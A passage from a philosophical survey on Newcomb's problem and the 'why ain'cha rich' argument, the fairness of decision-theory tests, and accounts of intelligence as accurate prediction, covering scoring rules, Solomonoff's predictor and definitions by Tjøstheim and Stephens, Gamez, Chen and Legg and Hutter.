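The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes causal and evidential decision theory as agreeing that outcomes depend on acts but disagreeing over whether the dependence that matters is causal or merely evidential. Under causal decision theory, she should consider only what her choice can cause, and it can't change what is in the box. If *p* is the probability that the box is full, taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so on this theory she should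 take both, whatever *p* is.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

People who favour taking one box ask those who favour taking both, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Everyone can work out beforehand that one-boxers will finish $979,000 ahead on average. Ordinary luck can't explain this gap, because more trials would only make it clearer. One-boxers conclude that taking both boxes is irrational and that causal decision theory is wrong to recommend it.

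Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied that if someone is good at predicting behaviour and pays well for predicted irrationality, then irrational people will do well. On this view the two-boxer is poor because the situation penalises rationality, just as a sane man is easier to rob than Parfit's drugged one. David Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, considered whether a predictor could instead reward choices that are irrational by the evidential standard. He concluded that this is impossible. Once the predictor convincingly announces that he has rewarded a certain choice in advance, making that choice becomes evidence of being rich, so evidential decision theory recommends it. An evidential reasoner will therefore never have to give Gibbard and Harper's excuse in a problem of this form, though philosophers dispute whether that counts in favour of her theory.

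Greene thinks the excuse misdescribes the problem. The predictor pays people it predicts will take one box, whatever their reasons, so someone who takes one box out of superstition gets the million too. A causal theorist can accept this correction and still say that taking one box is irrational, that the predictor happens to pay for it, and that rational people will therefore end up poorer.

Her better complaint is that the comparison is unfair. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. Suppose a dealer offers northerners $5,000 for choosing a truck and southerners $50 for choosing a hatchback, with nothing for choosing the other vehicle. Nearly everyone takes the money. The people who choose trucks end up far richer, but a southerner who chooses the hatchback does nothing wrong,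 since a truck would have earned her nothing.

A comparison seems fair only if people's circumstances are the same apart from their choices and whatever those choices make a difference to. This condition rules out comparing northerners with southerners. Whether it rules out comparing one-boxers with two-boxers depends on what "make a difference" means. If it means "cause", the comparison is unfair, because most one-boxers had a million dollars in front of them that their choice did not cause to be there. If it means "give evidence about", the comparison is fair. So the argument works against causal decision theory only for people who have already rejected the causal reading, a result Lewis called a standoff.

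### Wealth received and wealth created

A tester might try to break the standoff by putting both people in the same circumstances. Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, tries several ways of doing this through a dialogue between a one-boxer and a two-boxer, and finds that each fails. One difficulty comes from a game in which a predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $100 behind whichever of two doors, one black and one white, he expects the player not to open. Someone who always opens the black door averages $20. Someone who always opens the white door would average $80 if given the same series of games, but only because the predictor had prepared those games for the first player. The comparison would therefore be between a predictable player and an unpredictable one.

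Gallow's two-boxer therefore stops trying to equalize circumstances and asks how well each person did in the circumstances she got. This is close to judging methods by their regret. A two-boxer has no regret whether the opaque box is full or empty, while a one-boxer always has $1,000 of regret. The two-boxer concludes that we should judge people's rationality by the wealth their choices create, not the wealth they end up with.

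Another of Gallow's games shows a drawback of this standard. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor, who is right 90% of the time, expected the player to take Y, and is otherwise empty. People who take X average $10, and would have averaged $20 by taking Y from the same pairs of envelopes. People who take Y get $20, and would have averaged $90 by taking X. Taking X wastes $10 on average and taking Y wastes $70, so the two-boxer recommends X, although she knows she will average half as much money by taking it. Her position is consistent, but someone who plays for money has a good reason to prefer the other standard.

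The ways of combining scores from different circumstances assume that choosing a method does not affect which circumstances its user meets. Predictors can violate this assumption. When they do, rankings by average score and by regret can disagree even if everyone agrees on the scores and on how often each kind of person meets each circumstance.

### Evidential reasoners who end up poorer

In 2008 Frank Arntzenius described a case meant to show that evidential reasoners can also predictably end up poor. Schwarz gives it as an example of evidential decision theory doing worse than causal decision theory. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it.

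An evidential reasoner who is told that she will win her bet compares winning $1 on the Yankees with winning $2 on the Red Sox. If she is told that she will lose, she compares losing $2 with losing $1. Either way she bets on the Red Sox, so she loses an average of 70 cents a game (0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1). Arntzenius argues that a causal reasoner always bets on the Yankees, because neither her bet nor the announcement affects the game, and she gains an average of 70 cents a game.

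Ahmed and Price (2010), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, object that the example is subtly incoherent. In a 2014 book that Gallow draws on, Ahmed also holds that we should compare only people who face the same choice with the same evidence. Among bettors who hear they will win, those who back the Red Sox get $2 and those who back the Yankees get $1. Among those who hear they will lose, the Red Sox backers lose less. On this view, evidential reasoners do better in each group, and are poorer overall only because they are more often in the losing group.

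This reply sounds much like the two-boxer's complaint about opportunities, and it has an awkward consequence in a case that Yudkowsky and Soares use against evidential decision theory. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. An evidential reasoner who receives the letter pays, because paying proves that her house has no termites.

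Suppose 1% of such rumours are true. Homeowners who would pay get the letter whenever they have no termites, so they lose $10,990 on average (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000). Those who would refuse lose an average of $10,000, all from termite damage. Among people who receive the letter, however, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000. This comparison makes paying look better, although paying never prevents termite damage. It misleads because a homeowner's method determines when she gets the letter. Comparing methods among people with the same evidence is fair only if the methods don't affect who gets that evidence.

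Evidential reasoners also do badly in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. If they can see the million, leaving the $1,000 behind gives them no further evidence that the million is there, so they take both boxes, as causal reasoners do. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the million out. People who would take only the box with the million usually find the million in it.

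Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, adds a series of choices in which evidential reasoners do predictably worse. He thinks that for almost any two theories, someone can devise a case that favours either one. If he is right, ending up richer in a single problem shows very little, and a theory's success would count only if it held across many problems.

### Testing theories instead of acts

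Greene proposes to study decision theory experimentally, the way we test drugs. In Newcomb's problem, an experimenter could vary the act while keeping the contents of the boxes fixed, and would find that taking both boxes causes a gain of $1,000. Or she could vary the decision theory that people follow, starting before the prediction, and would find that theories recommending one box make their followers much richer. Both results are correct. Greene thinks people who disagree about Newcomb's problem mostly disagree about which experiment measures rationality.

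He prefers the second experiment because it would be odd for rationality to be a handicap once we have removed differences in goals, abilities, beliefs and luck. He calls a theory "success-first" if it is justified by how well its followers do. Thomas Schelling took a similar approach to games of coordination. If two people in separate rooms win a prize for naming the same side of a coin, they will win half the time by choosing at random. Most people say "heads" and win much more often. Schelling was willing to call their rule rational because it works, even though nobody had derived it from axioms.

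Greene's experiment doesn't always favour the evidential answer. Suppose Susan enjoys smoking and believes that it is correlated with lung cancer only because one condition causes both. Evidential decision theory seems to tell her to abstain, since smoking would be evidence that she has the condition. But neither her choice nor the theory she follows affects whether she has it, so a theory that tells her to abstain would only deprive her of a pleasure.

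As controls, Greene stipulates that the people in these thought experiments have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, and that nobody is rewarded or punished for following the theory itself. If a demon kills everyone who follows causal decision theory, their deaths are no evidence against the theory, just as poisoning the patients who took a flu drug wouldn't show that the drug is useless.

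The starting point also matters, because if the predictor made his forecast before the woman was born, her adopting a theory can't have influenced it. Greene says that an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced her rather than her own rationality. This is a serious limit, because her choice may feel the same to her whether the forecast came before or after she adopted the theory. Edward McClennen's theory, on which people should keep their resolutions, has a related weakness, since it helps only those who hear about the prediction early enough to make a resolution.

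Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem of timing by dropping the requirement of causal influence. In functional decision theory, a person should act on whichever output of her decision procedure would have the best results, counting its effects on anyone who accurately predicts that procedure. They compare her act to a working calculator's answer. It makes little sense to imagine the calculator answering 3159 to 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. Similarly, they think it is a mistake to imagine her act changing while the output of her decision procedure, and with it an accurate prediction, stays the same. Under their theory, it is rational to take one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, to refuse the blackmailer and the termite letter, and for Susan to smoke. But applying the theory requires working out what else would be different if a procedure had a different output, and they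 admit they have no general method for this.

### What makes a problem fair

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can win everywhere, since a mind reader could pay people for following a rival theory. They claim success for functional decision theory only in "fair" problems, where people have accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on their behaviour in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, because the predictor responds only to whether people will take one box. They have not found a fair problem in which functional decision theory loses to a rival, but they defined fairness and looked for the problems themselves.

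Yudkowsky and Soares also point out a gap in the definition. Suppose someone copies a follower of functional decision theory and fines anybody who acts as the copy does. The fine depends only on behaviour, but the follower will always pay it, while followers of other theories may escape. It seems fairer to test each person against a copy of herself, but Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to make this substitution in general.

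The phrase "the problem at hand" is harder to apply. In the version with two clear boxes, a causal reasoner who finds the first box empty can object that she lost a million because of what she would have done had it been full. If seeing a full box and seeing an empty one are separate problems, she loses money in one because of how she would behave in the other, which Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call unfair. If they are parts of one problem, the test is fair. Someone who judges whole plans will count one problem, and someone who judges each choice as it comes will count two, so the definition can't settle which of them is right.

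We can define fairness without using any theory's idea of dependence. We could call a test fair if any two methods that would make the same choices in every possible situation always get the same expected score. This definition excludes the demon who kills causal theorists for being causal theorists, but it includes Newcomb's problem. A stricter definition lets the score depend only on chance and on the choices people actually make, not on what they would do in other situations. Legg and Hutter's formula meets this stricter condition because its environments respond only to what has already happened. Under this condition, the million is equally likely to be there for everyone, so two-boxers get $1,000 more on average.

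Neither definition mentions causal, evidential or functional decision theory, so neither is circular. But Newcomb's problem is fair under the wider definition and unfair under the narrower one, and people will tend to choose between them according to whether they think it is legitimate to pay someone based on a prediction of her behaviour. A causal theorist can accept that the problem is fair in the wider sense and still deny that average wealth measures the rationality of the choice.

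### How much predictors should count

For someone choosing a method to follow from now on, the dispute is partly about how often she will meet people who can predict her. Suppose she can't tell whether the boxes come from the 99% predictor or from someone who tossed a coin to decide whether to fill the opaque one. Compared with always taking both boxes, always taking only the opaque box gains her $979,000 on average with the predictor and loses her $1,000 with the coin tosser. She therefore earns more on average by taking one box if more than about one offer in 980 comes from the predictor. If she can tell them apart, she can take one box from the predictor and both from the coin tosser.

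Nobody offers people a million dollars on these terms, but people often act on less accurate predictions of one another. An employer who leaves a cashier alone with the till has predicted that he won't steal, and people known to give in to threats tend to receive more of them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such problems to be more common for computer programs, because programs are easier to copy and predict than people. A method that ignores what others expect of its user may therefore do well on a test of solitary choices but badly on a test of dealings with people who know her.

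Results like these can show which disposition is useful to have, but not that each act it leads to is the best one available at the time. If many homeowners kept Parfit's drug, and those who took it lost fewer children and less gold, that would be an excellent reason to keep some in the house, but it would not be evidence that a man who asks a robber to shoot his family is thinking clearly.

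## Intelligence defined as the capacity to predict

Some researchers define intelligence as the capacity to predict and leave out success in action, partly because forecasts are easier to judge than actions. To score a car buyer, a tester has to know what she wants, and if someone is predicting her choices, the tester also has to decide which comparisons are fair. A forecast of rain can be scored by waiting to see whether it rains, and the weather doesn't depend on what the forecaster wants or says. Some forecasts, however, affect whether they come true. If depositors believe a forecast that their bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail.

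### Scoring a forecast

If a forecaster says the chance of rain is 80% and it rains, she should get more credit than someone who said 50% and less than someone who said 95%. Under the logarithmic rule, her loss in bits is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability she gave to what happened. Someone who says 50% loses one bit whether or not it rains. Someone who says 80% loses 0.32 bits if it rains and 2.32 bits if it stays dry. When it stays dry, a forecaster who said 99% loses 6.64 bits, and one who said 100% has an infinite loss.

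*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* (If Anyone Builds It), which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, explains that simply awarding her 0.8 points for the 80% she put on rain would reward her for claiming to be certain. Suppose she thinks the chance is 80%. She can expect 0.68 points on average if she says so (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but 0.8 if she says 100%. Under the logarithmic rule, her average loss is 0.72 bits if she says 80%, 0.85 if she says 60% and 1.34 if she says 99%. In general, if she believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*, her expected loss is −*q* log₂ *p* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *p* = *q*. Statisticians call a rule "proper" if forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe.

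Other rules are proper too, including one that uses the squared error, (1 − *p*)². A further advantage of the logarithmic rule is that the total loss doesn't depend on how the tester divides up a question. Suppose the forecaster gives a blue sky a probability of 80%, and dry ground 90% if the sky is blue, which implies 72% for both together. If both happen, her separate losses of 0.32 and 0.15 bits add up to 0.47, the same as the loss for a single forecast of 72%. Her squared errors, 0.04 and 0.01, add up to 0.05, but the squared error for the single forecast is 0.08.

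Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that there is roughly one good way to score predictions, the logarithmic rule. Someone who doesn't mind if the score depends on how questions are divided could still prefer squared errors, and the two rules can rank forecasters differently. Suppose it rains on nine days out of ten, and one forecaster gives a 99% chance of rain every day while another gives 70%. The cautious forecaster wins under the logarithmic rule, losing 6.37 bits in total while the confident one loses 6.77. The confident forecaster wins under squared errors, with a total of 0.98 against 1.30.

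The tester also has to choose the questions. If one forecaster is better on rainfall and another on elections, their overall ranking depends on how many questions of each kind the tester asks. This is the problem of weighting circumstances again. A tester can score a single forecast without knowing anyone's goals, but may need to know those goals to choose the questions, since a farmer cares more about frost than a sailor does.

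### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a method for predicting any sequence of bits. It starts with every possible computer program and discards those whose output doesn't match the bits seen so far. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2^(−length). The probability that the next bit is 1 is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that output 1 next.

Suppose the sequence so far is 010101 and only three programs fit it. A 10-bit program alternates forever, so it prints 0 next. A 14-bit program and a 15-bit program both print 1 next. Their weights are in the ratio 32 : 2 : 1, so the predictor gives 0 a probability of 32/35, or about 91%. (In reality, infinitely many programs fit any finite sequence.)

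If the sequence involves chance, each program can give probabilities for the next bit instead of printing it. After each bit, the predictor multiplies every program's weight by the probability the program gave that bit. Its next forecast is the weighted average of the programs' probabilities.

This procedure limits the predictor's total loss:

1. The probability it gives to a whole sequence is a sum over all the programs. Each program contributes its starting weight times the probability it gave to that sequence.
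2. Suppose the program that describes the true process is *K* bits long. The sum is at least as large as this program's contribution, which is 2^(−*K*) times the probability it gave to the sequence.
3. Taking logarithms, the predictor's total loss is at most *K* bits more than the true program's, however long the sequence is.

If *K* is 100, the predictor's average excess over 10,000 forecasts is at most 0.01 bits. If no chance is involved, the true program loses nothing, so the predictor loses at most 100 bits in total. It loses more than one bit whenever it gives less than 50% to what happens, so it can favour the wrong answer fewer than 100 times, even in an infinite sequence. Solomonoff proved a similar limit for squared errors. The squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones have an expected total of at most about 0.35*K*.

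Nobody can run this predictor. Some of the programs that fit the data run forever without printing another bit, and because of the halting problem, no general procedure can identify them all. We can approximate the predictor by running more programs for longer, but we can't tell in general how close the approximation is.

No predictor that a computer can run could provide the same guarantee as Solomonoff's. For any such predictor, there is a sequence in which each bit is always the one it gave the lower probability, so it loses at least one bit in every round forever. But a fairly short program can generate that sequence by running the predictor and printing the less probable bit each time. Solomonoff's predictor would therefore lose only a limited amount in total on the same sequence.

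The Legg–Hutter measure of success also favours short programs, and Legg and Veness trace it partly to Solomonoff's work. In Solomonoff's predictor, the weights are starting beliefs that enough data will correct, but in a test they determine how much each environment counts, regardless of the data. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) points out that the simplest problems get a very high weight. Expecting simple patterns may be sensible in forecasting, but a test made up mostly of simple problems shows little about who can solve hard ones.

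### Intelligence as accurate prediction

Solomonoff's predictor has no goals and takes no actions, so it is intelligent only if prediction is enough for intelligence. Trond Tjøstheim and Andreas Stephens, of Lund University, argued in 2022 that in nature it very nearly is. They complained that definitions based on achieving goals leave out how organisms achieve them, and they defended two theses:

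- Intelligence can be approximated as accurate prediction.
- General intelligence can be approximated as the ability to find patterns, separate them from their original context and use them to predict accurately in other contexts, together with the ability to transform and compare things in the mind.

By "general" they mean that the ability applies widely. They set aside IQ tests and *g*.

They divide accuracy into trueness and precision. If a lion expects prey at a watering hole and prey comes, its prediction is true. If it expects an antelope in the morning and one comes then, its prediction is also precise.

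Their argument for the first thesis starts from the fact that nerves take time to carry signals and muscles take time to move a body. A lion that runs to where an antelope is now will arrive after the antelope has gone, just as an anti-aircraft gunner who aims directly at a plane will miss it. An animal whose surroundings change faster than it can react therefore has to predict, and the more accurately it predicts, the better its chances of surviving and reproducing. Some obstacles require more accurate predictions than others. A deer can get past a fallen tree in several ways, and the tree doesn't respond to what the deer does. A predator or a rival can also make predictions, so each side gains by becoming harder to predict and better at predicting.

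The argument for the second thesis is about animals that live in varied surroundings. Bacteria around a hot vent on the ocean floor meet much the same conditions all their lives, but a city crow finds food in parks, streets and bins. If the crow can apply what it learned in one place to another, it uses less energy and takes less risk than if it started again by trial and error. Its predictions lose some detail, but they only have to be better than guesses. An animal that can imagine an action and compare the result with what it wants can also avoid a failed attempt. Tjøstheim and Stephens cite a study in which urban finches solved problems better than rural ones.

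An animal can predict very well without being generally intelligent. *Portia*, a jumping spider that hunts other spiders, plucks their webs and adjusts the rhythm until the resident responds as *Portia* wants. It can also plan a detour that takes its prey out of sight. But it seems to learn little over the long term, and it lives in a fairly stable environment. Tjøstheim and Stephens regard it as highly intelligent for a spider, but within a narrow range.

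These arguments show that accurate prediction is useful to many animals. Long legs are useful too, so we need a further reason to identify intelligence with prediction. Tjøstheim and Stephens offer this identification only as an approximation, and the natural way to judge an approximation is by how well it fits the cases we already have views about.

#### Prediction for the sake of control

Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025), in *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, give action a larger role. They describe intelligent behaviour as adaptive control, in which an organism with limited information tries to reduce its uncertainty about a changing environment. They doubt that this account fits large language models (AI systems trained to predict text), which they think are good at abstract prediction but poor at adapting what they know to new contexts.

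*Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control Guided by Accurate Prediction* (2025) calls the missing step "re-concretisation". A crow that hides food from other crows in a forest can use the same strategy beside a river, but it has to move around and look to find out how to hide food with straw and a riverbank instead of leaves and trees. The paper argues that AI systems will probably fail at this because they have no body to get such feedback, and it mentions the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, as a task that requires the skill. AI models now score highly on the first version of the puzzles, so a system can evidently do well on them without a body, though crows may still need one to adapt their strategies.

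The paper also holds that how accurate an organism's predictions are depends on how useful they are for action. This makes the definition fit animals better. But if a prediction counts as accurate only when it helps the animal, good predictors succeed by definition, and we can't find out by observation whether prediction and success go together. To test that, we have to score predictions separately from their usefulness, as the logarithmic rule does.

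### A measure without goals

Gamez (2021) objected that the existing universal measures of intelligence depended on goals and rewards, and proposed one based on accurate prediction. An obvious attraction is that we can test an animal, such as a bat, without first deciding what it wants. In *Prediction and Intelligence*, Gamez accepts that test batteries have some plausibility for people, because we broadly agree about which human behaviour is intelligent, though there is much less agreement about the behaviour of bats.

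In *P*, Gamez (2025) sets out a new version that adds up the accuracy of an agent's predictions as it interacts with its normal environment. The measure also accounts for how complex the predictions and the perceived environment are, using Kolmogorov complexity, as the Legg–Hutter formula does. Without some such correction, an agent that sat in a dark room all day could score highly by correctly predicting darkness every second. Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so a practical test has to use a substitute, such as the size of a compressed file.

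Gamez tried the algorithm on an agent in a virtual maze and on one that predicted time-series data, and reports that it could measure the intelligence of both. These experiments tested whether the calculation is practical. His larger aim is to put people, animals and AI systems on one ratio scale, which would have a true zero, like weight, so that "twice as intelligent" would make sense. Tests on two agents in simple settings can't show whether such a scale would rank a person, a crow and a chess program sensibly.

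Comparing agents that live in different worlds is also difficult. Gamez holds that a single score requires adding up an agent's results over all its *umwelts*, the environments as the agent perceives them. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that nobody could list them all, so any actual test will be biased towards the ones it includes. Removing goals from the measure therefore removes one of the tester's choices, but she still has to choose the environments.

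### Forecasting rain and carrying an umbrella

Chen compares six definitions of intelligence, based on IQ tests, complex problem solving, reward, adaptation, learning efficiency and prediction. He judges them by four standards that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed for replacing a loose everyday concept with a precise one. The new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful for science and simple. Zoologists, for example, stopped counting whales as fish because a narrower concept of fish was more useful to them, not because they discovered that everyone had been using the word falsely.

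Defining intelligence as prediction does well by most of these standards. The definition is simple, and a tester can check a forecast far more easily than whether someone has adapted to life. Chen thinks its main weakness is that it differs too much from the everyday concept of intelligence. If two people both accurately predict rain but only one takes an umbrella, they are equally intelligent under this definition. Systems that forecast weather or earthquakes would also be intelligent, even though they don't act on their forecasts.

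A defender can reply that a weather system is a more extreme case of *Portia*, very accurate in one domain but unable to transfer that accuracy to others. It is therefore intelligent under the first thesis but not generally intelligent under the second. She can also argue that although calling a weather system intelligent sounds odd, the oddness is worth accepting if the new concept is useful enough. In Carnap's own example, saying that a whale was not a fish once sounded odd too.

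Learning, speed and creativity raise further problems, and Tjøstheim and Stephens concede that their definition doesn't cover every aspect of intelligence. Learning is the easiest to include. A child who starts with poor forecasts and improves quickly may be less accurate today than an old almanac. But if the tester adds up losses from the beginning, in a subject that is new to everyone, the faster learner will have the lower total. A deadline partly accounts for speed, because someone who needs a week to work out tomorrow's weather will have no forecast to score. But finishing before the deadline doesn't improve the score.

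Creativity is harder to explain as prediction. In a puzzle by the psychologist Karl Duncker, people have to fix a candle to a wall using tacks and a box of matches. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle on it. Someone good at prediction will see that this works as soon as somebody suggests it. But she may never think of using the box as a shelf, in which case she has no prediction to make.

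#### Chen's amendment

Chen therefore defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". He calls the second part "gainability" and divides it into thinking of possible actions, which is meant to cover creativity, and judging how good their results would be. He also divides prediction into a slower kind, in which we simulate the future and revise our expectations, and a fast kind that relies on recognizing patterns, as when someone jumps out of the way of a truck.

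In one of Chen's examples, two people both foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls. The other reserves olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune by renting them out when demand is high. They predicted equally well, but Chen thinks the second is more intelligent because she made better use of the prediction. The benefit has to result from the prediction, so someone who happened to inherit some presses would get no credit. Von Kriegstein's condition for competent success similarly excluded lucky car buyers.

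The amendment deals with the weather system and the umbrella, but it brings back the problems of judging success. The person who left her umbrella at home may like the rain, in which case she has lost nothing. The person who saved oil may have had no money to reserve presses, so the difference in profit may reflect wealth as much as intelligence. We need to know what each person wanted and could have done.

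Tjøstheim and Stephens leave benefit out of their definition of intelligence, according to Chen largely because benefit depends on the observer's opinion. When an animal licks a wound, an observer who thinks licking helps it heal will call the behaviour intelligent, and one who thinks it causes infection won't. Chen replies that the everyday concept of intelligence is already partly subjective, since it involves people's beliefs and desires. But whether licking helps is a factual question that a trial could answer, although a trial couldn't settle how much the animal should care about healing compared with, say, relief from itching.

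The definition also doesn't specify how much weight to give prediction and how much to give benefit. Chen suggests testing a laundry robot in a simulated world. The tester would ask it when to hang the clothes out and when to bring them in, and later measure how wet they are. This gives one score for prediction and another for benefit. If one robot forecasts better but another ends up with drier clothes, we can't say which is more intelligent without knowing how much each score counts.

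The definition is hard to apply even to some cases that seem clear. Chen says that AI systems now in commercial use lack spontaneous prediction or gainability, and so aren't intelligent. But one of his main examples of intelligence is a chess player who foresees the results of moves and uses that foresight to gain an advantage. A chess program also considers possible moves, predicts the replies and evaluates the resulting positions. Chen could answer that winning doesn't benefit the program, but then the definition would depend on what can have interests, which no test of prediction or performance measures.

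### The dispute over the word

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. They range from "the capacity to acquire capacity" to whatever intelligence tests measure. Most concern learning, reasoning, adapting or achieving goals, and none mentions prediction. The closest may be one by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, which refers to trial and error in the imagination. Legg and Hutter say it is hard to argue that any definition is objectively correct, but they consider some more precise and general than others. Their own definition combines features that many of the others share.

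The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, including skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. One objection is that a brilliant student who can never make herself start an essay is bad at achieving her goals, but we would still call her intelligent. Some contributors to LessWrong would therefore reserve the word for forming accurate models of the world, which is close to epistemic rationality. By that definition, a system that only watched and understood could be extremely intelligent.

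Wei Dai, a computer engineer, asked on the same site whether intelligence and rationality differ. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals efficiently in many domains, and instrumental rationality is choosing actions that lead to the outcomes one prefers, they seem to be the same thing. He suggested that they have separate research communities mainly for historical reasons. Theorists of rationality began with ideal agents that had unlimited computing power, while AI researchers began with modest tasks and very little computing power. He thought we do distinguish the two when we talk about people, using "intelligence" for the mental power that IQ tests measure and "rationality" for learnable skills in overcoming biases.

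Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering, where steering means getting the world into a state one prefers. On If Anyone Builds It, they compare intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but both turn energy into motion. Similarly, the stock market predicts within the narrow domain of share prices, and the program Stockfish steers chess games towards checkmate. They remark that "Words are just words" and don't insist on this definition.

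These uses lead to different verdicts on the same weather system:

| Source | What "intelligence" refers to | Is a weather system intelligent? | Does scoring it require a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tjøstheim and Stephens | Accurate prediction | Yes, in one domain | No |
| Legg and Hutter | Achieving goals in many environments | Hardly at all | Yes |
| If Anyone Builds It | Prediction and steering | It does the predicting but not the steering | Only for steering |
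| Chen | Prediction and benefiting from it | No | Yes |

The disagreement about the weather system is only about whether to call it "intelligent". Everyone can agree that it forecasts rain accurately, can't forecast much else and never acts on its forecasts. Once they agree on this, only the choice of word remains. The same is true of the student who can't start her essays. Yudkowsky advises removing the word "rational" wherever a sentence can do without it, and this works well for "intelligent" too.

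The word "prediction" can also cause verbal disputes. According to predictive processing, the theory of the brain that Tjøstheim and Stephens build on, a creature can reduce the mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses by changing either the prediction or the world. If I "predict" that I will be holding a cup and then pick it up, I have made the prediction come true. Someone who uses the word this broadly can describe every successful action as accurate prediction, but a forecaster would call my "prediction" about the cup an intention. Forecasting and acting are different abilities in either usage.

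Other disagreements remain after everyone has agreed on what the words mean. Suppose Ann and Ben each forecast the faults in 100 used cars and then buy one car for each of 100 customers. Ann loses 0.4 bits per forecast, and her customers finish with $1,600 on average. Ben loses 0.6 bits per forecast, but his customers finish with $1,750 on average. A test of prediction ranks Ann first and a test of results ranks Ben first, whatever the tests are called. Which of them is the better hire depends on whether the customer wants forecasts or a car. A researcher can usually substitute one test for the other if pairs like this are rare, but will often be wrong to do so if they are common.

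Wei Dai raised the possibility that there is no simple theory of how to achieve arbitrary goals with limited computing power. In that case, general intelligence would need many specialized parts, and rationality might be just one of them, the part that detects and corrects the others' errors. This is a claim about how capable agents work, and it could be false however we define "intelligence" and "rationality".

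Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that as minds with the same information get better at predicting, their predictions will converge, because they are all predicting the same world. Their goals need not converge, just as two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides. They also think that any mind that works well can be described roughly as a set of predictions and a separate set of preferences. Aesop's fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If he later refuses them when they are cheap, he does worse than he could have, because he let his failure affect his prediction of how they would taste.

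But the two kinds of work are hard to separate in practice, as If Anyone Builds It acknowledges. A physicist who wants to predict better has to design experiments, get stronger magnets when the first ones prove too weak and decide what to think about next. Even a system whose only task is to predict may need to plan and pursue goals to do it well. No definition can settle whether an agent must also predict well to succeed in many circumstances, because that depends on agents and their environments.

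## Why success across many circumstances may require prediction

To choose well between actions, a person usually needs some idea of what each would lead to. Schurz and Hertwig turn this observation into an argument:

1. Whatever someone's goal is, she has to choose among the actions open to her, and she does best by choosing the one with the highest expected payoff.
2. To find that action, she has to predict the conditions she will act in and what each action would lead to in those conditions.
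3. Her success in the decision therefore depends on her success in a matching prediction problem.
4. So better predictions will, by and large, make her actions more successful, whatever her goal is.

Schurz and Hertwig conclude that predictive success is the part of instrumental rationality that all goals share, so cooks, clerks and pilots don't need different kinds of rationality. For example, knowing the best temperature for roasting meat helps anyone who wants a roast, though a vegetarian will object to that goal. Like any means-end argument, theirs needs a value premise, and they assume that it is generally good to help people reach their goals.

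The words "by and large" allow for placebo effects. According to Schurz, believing that a sleeping pill works accounts for more than half the success of a real one. Someone who correctly predicts that her pill contains only sugar loses this benefit. A person who expects someone he loves to visit in an hour is happy for that hour, even if nobody comes. Schurz thinks such benefits are worth giving up, because the habit of unjustified faith that produces them also makes people dogmatic. He may be right, but in these cases a less accurate belief serves a goal better.

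Another difficulty is that the person who makes the prediction may not be the one who acts. Schurz and Hertwig imagine two websites that recommend cars by different methods. Someone who tests the methods and claims that one is better for men in their twenties is predicting that those who use it will be more satisfied. A man who just buys the car with the lowest mileage need not predict anything. Tit for Tat won Axelrod's tournaments without forecasting its opponents' moves, and in the first one it finished ahead of Downing, which estimated how its opponents would respond. The argument shows that accurate predictions would be enough to identify the best action, but not that everyone who acts successfully must have them.

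### Cognitive success

Schurz and Hertwig also propose a way to measure predictive success:

cognitive success = ecological validity × applicability

A prediction's score is the highest possible score minus a loss that grows with the error. Ecological validity is a method's average score on the predictions it makes. Applicability is the proportion of the intended questions for which the method makes a prediction.

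Suppose one mechanic forecasts breakdowns for only one model of Toyota, which makes up 5% of the cars people ask her about, and she is always right. Her cognitive success is 1 × 0.05 = 0.05. Another mechanic forecasts breakdowns for 90% of the cars and is right 70% of the time, so he scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. He is more useful to someone who needs one source of advice about all sorts of cars, though someone with that Toyota should still ask the first mechanic.

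The result depends on which questions count as intended. Schurz and Hertwig point out that a hammer is no worse for being unable to drill holes. They say the intended questions should reflect what a method's users in general want it for, so that people can't improve its score by counting only easy questions. This is reasonable, but it is another choice about which circumstances to include.

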